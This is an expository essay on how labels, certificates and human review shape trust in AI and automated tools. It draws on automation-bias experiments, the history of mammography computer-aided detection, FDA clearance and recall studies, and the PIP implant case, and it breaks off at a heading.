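Warnings on some items can raise trust in the items without them. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described this "implied truth effect" in experiments with news headlines. When some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, readers found the other false headlines more believable than they did when there were no warnings at all. They seem to have assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong. The effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when some true headlines were marked as verified by fact-checkers.

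Labels on AI-generated images have a similar side effect. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether the claims in 24 simulated social media posts were true. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve did not, and half of each set made false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and the last saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

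The labels made false claims with AI-generated images less believable, as intended, but they also made true claims with such images less believable. When labels were in use, false claims with ordinary photographs became more believable. The labels showed only where an image came from, but people used them to judge whether the accompanying claim was true. Accepting a diagnosis because of a data-protection label is a similar mistake.

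Seals for good products seem to have the opposite effect. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked 846 people in the UK to rate two invented AI systems each. Half saw the longer label on one system and no label on the other, and the rest saw no labels. The table compares the two groups' average ratings on the seven-point scales.

| What people rated | Group that saw a label | Group that saw no label |
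|---|---|---|
| First system (with the label, for the group that saw one): cognitive trust | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| First system: intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Second system (no label in either group): cognitive trust | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Second system: intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

Seeing a label on one system raised trust in that system by 0.79 points and lowered cognitive trust in the unlabelled system by 0.29 points. Affective trust in the unlabelled system did not change measurably.

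Both groups had read that some AI systems have a certification label, and every unlabelled system came with a notice that it had not received one. That notice may have lowered the ratings of unlabelled systems. If so, the label itself raised ratings by less than 0.79 points, and the notice accounts for the rest.

A missing mark can be a good or bad sign, depending on what the mark means. Suppose again that 20 of 100 products are faulty. Assessors examine a random half of them with a test that catches 40% of faulty products and never fails a sound one. The 50 they examine include 10 faulty products, and the test catches 4. The assessors can put either a warning on the 4 that failed or a seal on the 46 that passed.

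| Scheme | Products without a mark | Faulty ones among them | Chance that an unmarked product is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Warning on products that failed | 96 | 16 | 17% |
| Seal on products that passed | 54 | 14 | 26% |

People are right to trust a product slightly more if it has no warning under a warning scheme, and slightly less if it has no seal under a seal scheme. They go wrong when they overestimate how thorough the assessment was. A buyer who believes that the assessors examined everything and found 95% of the faults would put the chance of a fault in a product without a warning at about 1%, when it is 17%. Under the seal scheme, the same buyer would conclude that every product without a seal is faulty, although about three-quarters of those products are sound.

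When a test is immature, warnings therefore create false confidence in everything the assessors missed or never examined, while seals create too much confidence in the products that carry them and too much suspicion of the rest. That suspicion may be useful if it makes people check unlabelled products more carefully, but it is unfair to small companies that cannot afford an assessment. De Almeida and colleagues expect the problem to be worse where certification is slow or biased.

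Issuers could avoid much of this by marking untested products differently from those that failed. For example, a purchasing website might list products as "passed", "failed" or "not assessed", so that buyers don't have to guess what a missing label means.

### When higher trust is too high

Most of these experiments cannot show that trust went beyond the evidence. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to trust the system more. MyJob does not exist, so it has no record of decisions that could show whether a rating of 5 out of 7 is too high. Pfeuffer set no thresholds for her three grades because she thinks objective criteria for them do not exist yet.

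In the Swiss survey, people rated their trust in AI for high-stakes uses at only 49 out of 100 before they saw the label and 58 after. The increase might have corrected unreasonable distrust, if the systems they had in mind were better than they thought.

One of de Almeida and colleagues' findings does suggest that people look at labels rather uncritically. In the third experiment, the label raised trust in hiring software about as much as in a music recommender. A careful reader might accept a brief check of software that suggests songs but want to know more about how software that rejects job applicants was checked. The researchers suggest that people assume the certifiers have already allowed for the higher risk. That assumption could easily be wrong if the certifiers' method is immature.

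A better test would use a real AI system whose accuracy the researchers know. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of measuring trust with general ratings unrelated to how well a system performs. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK worked through 15 cases with an AI system that classifies skin lesions. The researchers varied what people learned about the system beforehand to separate the effect of expectations from that of experience.

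A study of labels could copy this design and ask people, before the first case, how many of the 15 the AI will get right. Suppose people without a label predict 11 and people with one predict 14. The label has corrected an underestimate if the system gets 14 right, but it has turned an accurate prediction into an overestimate if the system gets 11 right. A general trust rating would rise by the same amount in both situations, so it would not show which had occurred.

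Even a correct prediction can reflect false confidence if it is right by luck. If the test behind the label cannot distinguish a system that gets 14 cases right from one that gets 11, the label does not justify predicting 14 for either. Researchers would therefore need to assign the label to several systems, wrongly as often as a real test would, and compare people's predictions with what a well-informed reader of the label would expect.

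The 2026 experiment on bacterial infestations came close to this, because some certified systems were unreliable. If unreliable systems were certified as often as reliable ones, the certificates carried no information and nothing about the systems justified the higher initial trust, though participants had no way of knowing this. In Erlei and colleagues' artificial market, by contrast, people knew how often the label was wrong and used the label to choose better systems. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that publishing the error rate made the difference, but an issuer could easily try it.

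None of these trust ratings measures how many errors people catch when they use a labelled product. Experts interviewed for another study, which OwnYourAI also summarises, wanted certifiers of medical decision-support systems to assess how well the AI and its users perform together. For the note-taking tool, a certifier could plant errors in the drafts and check whether doctors who know about the certificate correct fewer of them than doctors who don't.

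## Do people check less once they rely on an automated system?

People who rely on an automated aid tend to check less, and this automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A doctor using the note-taking tool makes an error of omission by overlooking an allergy that the draft leaves out, and an error of commission by signing a draft with the wrong dose.

Psychologists have studied both errors since the 1990s, mostly by making an aid fail and counting how many people notice. Most of these experiments varied the aid's advice, not its certificate. They are good evidence of what happens when people rely on a product, but the claim that a certificate makes people check less is partly an inference.

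### Where attention goes

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both errors to lapses in attention. People who use an aid usually have other work to do. Checking the aid takes effort and rarely reveals a problem, so they shift their attention to tasks that seem to need it more, and the habit strengthens the longer nothing goes wrong. Some people do look at the information that contradicts the aid but don't take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these lapses in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions prevent them.

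On this account, a better product is harder to supervise. If 2% of the note-taking tool's drafts contain a serious error, a doctor who reads every draft closely will find no serious error in 49 out of 50. If an assessment leads the developer to cut the rate to 1.5%, that becomes about 66 out of 67. Doctors might then check less because of their own experience with the tool, even if nobody told them about the assessment.

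### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this question in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not infallible, and that the gauges were always right, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

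The aid gave no instruction on six of 100 events and a wrong instruction on another six. The averages below come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

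Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. (The 6.0 in the third row is implied by the other figures, and students who received no instructions could hardly follow wrong ones.)

Even so, the aid helped overall. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the rest. If their behavior had stayed the same, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. This assumes all errors are equally bad, which is seldom true in a cockpit.

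The students relied on the aid too much even though they thought it was less accurate than it was. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. A survey of their trust would therefore have shown no false confidence.

Professional pilots behaved much the same in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

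### Doctors with wrong advice

In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, with a focus on healthcare. In the comparable clinical studies they pooled, wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no aid. If clinicians got 40% of a set of difficult cases wrong without an aid, wrong advice would raise that to about 50%. Most studies also found that the aids improved decisions on average, as the flight aid did.

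A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues produced much larger figures. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

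| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists but did not fully protect any of them. The drop is partly a product of the study's design, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones and so includes any help the radiologists got from the right ones. The opening run of 10 correct suggestions was also misleading. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get 10 randomly chosen cases right less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had some reason to expect a better one. Software in a real clinic should be wrong less often, though its errors may then be more surprising.

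*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

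Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the difference on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *when ai steers clinicians wrong*.

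The course evidently did not make the doctors immune to over-relying on the model. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors do worse with a model that is wrong half the time than with no model.

All of these participants worked on invented or selected cases, with no patient present. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's material from notes by those who had not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between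 the two groups.

This suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison could easily miss a few bad decisions among many ordinary ones, and it did not measure how often doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

### From bad advice to a reassuring sign

The closest evidence on certificates comes from experiments that present advice alongside something that makes it look well founded. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

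The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that at least one did.

Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues may have relied on the presence of citations instead of using them to check the AI's answers. The numbers are small, though, and the study did not assign good and bad citations at random. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, and a doctor who finds an answer convincing may read its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues also mention a study in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust in an AI's answers. Explanations don't reliably help people spot errors either. In a randomised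 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

A reader can compare a citation with the answer, whereas a certificate shows the user the institution and usually none of the evidence. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that doctors would judge the text and not the institution.

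A certificate may also reduce checking. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). A certificate could encourage the same feeling, because people may take it to mean that an expert has already done the checking.

But the same experiment also gives a reason to think an official seal might not change much. If people neglect to check an aid that they believe is wrong almost a fifth of the time, their habits seem to depend more on workload and convenience than on their opinion of the product. The experiment on certified systems for identifying bacterial infestations fits this, since the certificate lowered people's self-rated vigilance only until they had used the system.

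Certificates might do more harm through managers than through users. A hospital that buys a certified note-taking tool could decide that doctors need only 30 seconds to review a draft instead of two minutes. Doctors would miss more errors even if none of them had heard of the certificate, and an experiment on individual users would not detect this effect.

### Warnings and instructions to be careful

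Telling all the students with the flight aid that it made mistakes did not stop them from following its wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka tried stronger measures on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

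The on-screen reminder, a second crew member and the order to check made no measurable difference. Crews taught about the errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for crews with ordinary training. This teaching had no effect on the events that the aid failed to announce. The difference fits the attention account, because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check.

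Ventura and colleagues tested a more specific warning in their skin-lesion experiment. They told one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot. This group rated their trust in the individual predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for a group that had received only basic information.

The group with the warning trusted the predictions more than the basic group did. The warning may have had little to do with this, because that group also saw two sample predictions, which the basic group did not. A group that saw samples without the warning gave 71, too close to the warning group's 73 to tell apart. Perhaps any extra information makes a system seem more familiar, or an honest admission makes its developer seem more trustworthy.

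The paper concludes that disclosing limits can affect how well trust matches performance, but the result depends on how performance is measured. It also reports no sign that the match improved over the 15 cases. The experiment collected ratings, not decisions, so it cannot show whether anyone would have caught more errors.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) measured the decisions of 131 participants, who sorted 216 images into two categories, such as real and fake photographs, first alone and on a later day with advice from a pretend AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 45% over three blocks, and then recovered. All participants were told that the AI performed well but could make errors. Half were also told that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

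The researchers scored people with *d*′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate here would be the share of fake photographs that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of real ones that the person calls fake. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. The average *d*′ was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. At those levels, someone who favours neither answer would be correct about 68% and 82% of the time.

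Peters and Scharlau state in their abstract that the sceptical instruction made performance worse, but the difference was tiny. Advice raised *d*′ by 0.85 for people with the instruction and 0.89 for people without it, a gap equivalent to about half a percentage point of accuracy. Their discussion is more cautious and reports no change, with a slight tendency to worsen. People given the instruction accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the other group, but they gained a little less from right advice, which offset any benefit.

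General appeals to be careful therefore seem to have little effect, at least when people hear them once before they start. Peters and Scharlau cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance, though Skitka's "Verify" message appeared every time and did not reduce it. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which making people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's reduced over-reliance. But the doctors in the citation study also answered first, and they still gave up many right answers.

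### Human oversight as a safeguard

Developers and regulators often answer doubts about an AI product by promising that a person will review its output. Human review then serves as a method of assurance, so it matters what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a vendor advertises that a doctor reviews every note, and 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. The advertisement is true whether doctors catch 80% of the errors, which leaves 4 in patients' records, or 20%, which leaves 16. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

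In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Worse, he thought, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm to score benefit claims can answer its critics by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

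Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. His evidence that people are poor overseers is solid. It is harder to show that agencies adopt systems they would have rejected without human oversight, since an agency under pressure to save money might have bought the algorithm anyway and used it with no caseworker reviewing its output.

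The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI products according to their risk, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this rule puts too much weight on providers, when the bias also depends on the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. For example, the vendor of the note-taking tool can add a warning, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor sees.

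Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require awareness rather than regulate the risk of bias directly. A regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer was insufficiently aware, and the experiments with warnings suggest that an aware overseer may still miss errors. A product could therefore satisfy the rule with a notice that changes nobody's behaviour. They propose that the technical standards that support the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

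Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these failures involve people with too little time, training or power to do the job. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Some evidence suggests that such conditions matter. When Skitka trained people about specific errors, one kind of error fell by about a third. In a later experiment, she and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Doctors who saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations nearly always kept their own answer.

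Checking takes time, and saving time is often the reason for buying the product. In a randomised trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it but took longer. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day and checks each AI-drafted note for three minutes spends an hour and a half checking. If the tool saves less time than that, the hospital will be tempted to shorten the checks.

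Adding a second reviewer works only if the two are independent. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The pairs in Skitka's study did no better than individuals, but they shared a screen and only one person in each pair pressed the buttons. Two reviewers who never see each other's answers might do better, although the same confident suggestion from the AI could still sway both.

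Organisations can test how well their overseers catch problems. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and record how many the staff spot. A hospital could similarly add drafts with known errors to a doctor's queue and remove them before they reach a patient's record. It could then replace "reviewed by a doctor" with a statement such as "doctors caught 14 of 20 planted errors", and repeat the test whenever the tool or the workload changed.

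## Medical devices: early mammography software, certified implants and AI tools

Breast cancer screening is a good place to study early adoption because American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software for two decades with little evidence to support it, and researchers then tested its successor in a large randomised trial. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998.

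### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

Approval alone did little to spread the software. In 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare raised its payment for the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes the rapid uptake to this payment and to promising early trials.

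Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of the software's results in 2007. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities had started using the software between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare them before and after.

| At the seven facilities | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
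| Sensitivity (share of women with cancer whom radiologists flagged) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity could easily be chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, but the increases in false alarms and biopsies were too large to be chance. Fenton and colleagues estimated that for each additional cancer found, radiologists would call back about 157 women and 15 would have a biopsy. Even that cancer might be in situ, meaning it has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so.

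A follow-up in 2011 again found more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. These results weaken two possible defences of the software's earlier performance, that the radiologists were still learning and that the mammograms were on film.

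Some radiologists may even have done worse with the software. Among the 107 who read mammograms both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, and facilities may have used the software more for difficult cases. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities if the software had left them unmarked, which is the error of omission expected from automation bias.

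### Tests full of cancers

The early tests were misleading mainly because they included a far higher proportion of cancers than is found in a clinic. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a typical experiment from 2003. Nineteen radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, including 31 whose cancers were found only after a negative screening. With the software, the radiologists flagged 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without it, but they also wrongly flagged 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

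That looks like a fair trade-off in the test. The table shows the effect of the same changes in ordinary screening, where about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer.

| | In the test | In ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 120 | 10,000 |
| Women with cancer | 31 | 50 |
| Extra cancers found with the software | 3 | 5 |
| Extra false alarms | 6 | 690 |
| False alarms per extra cancer | 2 | About 140 |

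The last figure is close to the 157 that Fenton and colleagues estimated from real clinics. The match is partly coincidence, because the test used only cancers that an earlier screening had missed. But the calculation requires only the share of women with cancer, so anyone could have done it before Medicare started paying.

Lehman has since warned that results from such experiments with newer AI are unlikely to carry over directly to community practice, according to RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening*.

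### The Swedish trial

The newer AI in the Swedish trial is Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the mammogram without marks, and could then see marks on suspicious areas.

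The researchers planned to check safety after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists using the AI were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. Those radiologists were finding 6.1, against 5.1 in the comparison group, and did 44.3% fewer readings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the full results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

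The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

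About half of the gain in sensitivity comes from the additional tumours found in the AI group. According to ecancer, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in that group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Most of the extra diagnoses were therefore probably of tumours that would otherwise have stayed hidden for at least two years. If the AI group had had only 355 diagnoses, including its 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77% and the gain roughly half as large. Finding the additional tumours early will help some women, but others may be treated for something that would never have harmed them. Later rounds of screening should show how many women fall into each category.

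The old software and the new AI had different jobs, so it would be too simple to say that the first failed and the second works. American radiologists generally read alone, and the old software added marks to the mammograms they read. The Swedish AI mostly replaced a second reader. An earlier randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, had already concluded that one reader with the old software could be an alternative to two readers. Some of the Swedish success may therefore come from a better choice of task.

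The AI has almost certainly improved as well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a prospective study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, much as in the US. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant change in the number called back. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection also rose with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, and was higher with AI in Germany (6.7) than without it (5.7). These results come from ordinary screening programmes, where the old software had disappointed, although the comparisons were not randomised.

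### What early adoption cost and taught

Lehman and colleagues estimated that the old software cost the US more than $400 million a year. Lehman called it "a story of getting ahead of ourselves" in AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*. Medicare stopped paying for the software in 2018, according to UCLA Health, eleven years after Fenton's first study. At $400 million a year, that delay cost about $4 billion, not counting the biopsies.

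Americans learned from using the software, but they did not need to use it so widely to do so. Fenton and colleagues detected the rise in false alarms and biopsies from 31,186 mammograms read with the software at seven facilities. They calculated that finding out whether it also detected more cancers would take about 750,000 mammograms, half read with the software and half without. American clinics perform almost 39 million mammograms a year, so a few large regions could have supplied that many while the rest of the country waited.

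Learning this also depended on records that most industries lack. Both studies used data from a federally funded consortium that links mammograms to cancer registries. A radiologist who clears a woman with a tumour may never learn of the mistake, but the registry records her diagnosis. Without those records, people might have learned nothing from twenty more years of use.

The earlier work contributed to the later success. Nico Karssemeijer, who co-founded ScreenPoint Medical in 2014, was closely involved in developing ImageChecker, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *Prof. Nico Karssemeijer, PhD*. Lång and colleagues cite Fenton's results, and they limited the AI's marks to about 30% of mammograms because too many could distract radiologists and cause false alarms. It is less clear how Medicare's payments helped the Swedish trial. Sales of the old software may have kept skilled people in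 the field, but Transpara was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms from over ten countries, using a deep-learning technique that the old software lacked.

Payers may have had more false confidence in the software than doctors did. Lehman and colleagues mention a large experiment whose researchers concluded that the software's marks had no effect on radiologists overall. But Congress had ordered Medicare to cover the software, and a clinic that used it earned about $7 more per mammogram from Medicare and often over $20 more from private insurers, so a radiologist who thought the marks were useless had little reason to turn them off.

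In his 2015 commentary *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton argued that society should withhold broad investment in new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. But such studies need somebody to use the technology first, and Fenton's own research depended on seven early adopters. The Swedish researchers met both needs by using the AI on tens of thousands of women, with a comparison group and a limit at which they could stop.

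### Clearance, approval and recalls

Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission get it by one of two routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to give scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. The other route, 510(k) clearance, requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The older device may itself have entered the market by this route, so there can be a long chain of equivalent products, none of which has been through a clinical trial.

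US regulations forbid companies to present clearance as official approval, but readers still confuse the two. TechTarget wrote that the FDA had "approved" over 1,200 AI devices by July 2025, although nearly all AI devices have come through clearance.

The stricter regulatory route is not always the better guide to whether a device helps in practice. ImageChecker went through premarket approval, on evidence largely from selected mammograms, and then did not help in ordinary use. Transpara has only the less strict clearance in the US, yet it is supported by a randomised trial. A hospital would learn more by asking whether anyone has tested doctors and software together on ordinary patients than by asking which route a device took.

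Many AI devices have no such evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through 510(k). The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

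Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. That proves little by itself, since many AI devices that stayed on the market had no trials either. The odds ratio is better evidence because it compares the two groups. But the analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use, and a fault is more likely to be noticed in a device used in 5,000 hospitals than in one used in five hospitals. This might also explain part of why devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suspect the reason is pressure from investors to launch quickly.

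A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. A second team, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), later found a weaker result in a similar analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with published studies, but the plausible range is 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The researchers nevertheless conclude that missing evidence goes with more recalls. The two studies make a link between missing evidence and recalls likely but leave its size very uncertain, and they are not independent confirmations because they draw on largely the same devices.

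Recalls are also a poor measure of false confidence, because they catch products that malfunction. Software that marks what its makers designed it to mark gives no reason for a recall, even if radiologists do no better with it. So the low recall rates in both studies, 6.3% and 4.8%, do not show that the other devices help patients.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA either require human studies before clearance or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option resembles Utah's temporary agreements for AI prescriptions and would have suited the mammography software if the data had to come from ordinary clinics. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that hospital leaders look more closely at validation themselves.

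### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. In Europe, an implant maker needs a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices, before it can put the CE mark on its product. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents.

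The certificate covered PIP's quality system and the design of the implants as PIP had documented it. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants themselves inspected. Purchase records might have revealed the fraud, because PIP had to buy the silicone for thousands of implants.

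A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland after having her implants removed, and her case reached the Court of Justice. The court ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if evidence suggests that a device may not comply. It also held that the notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left liability to national law. German judges later rejected Schmitt's claim, while a French appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

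PIP's deception was fraud, which a better test of honestly described implants would not have stopped. The false confidence came from the scope of the certificate. A woman choosing an implant would assume that someone had checked what was inside it, but the rules at the time did not require this. An AI company's auditors are in a similar position if they read the company's documents and test whatever model it gives them, as at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose.

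The EU responded with a 2017 regulation that requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. This makes a fraud like PIP's riskier, but a company might still keep one going for several years between visits.

### The word "breakthrough"

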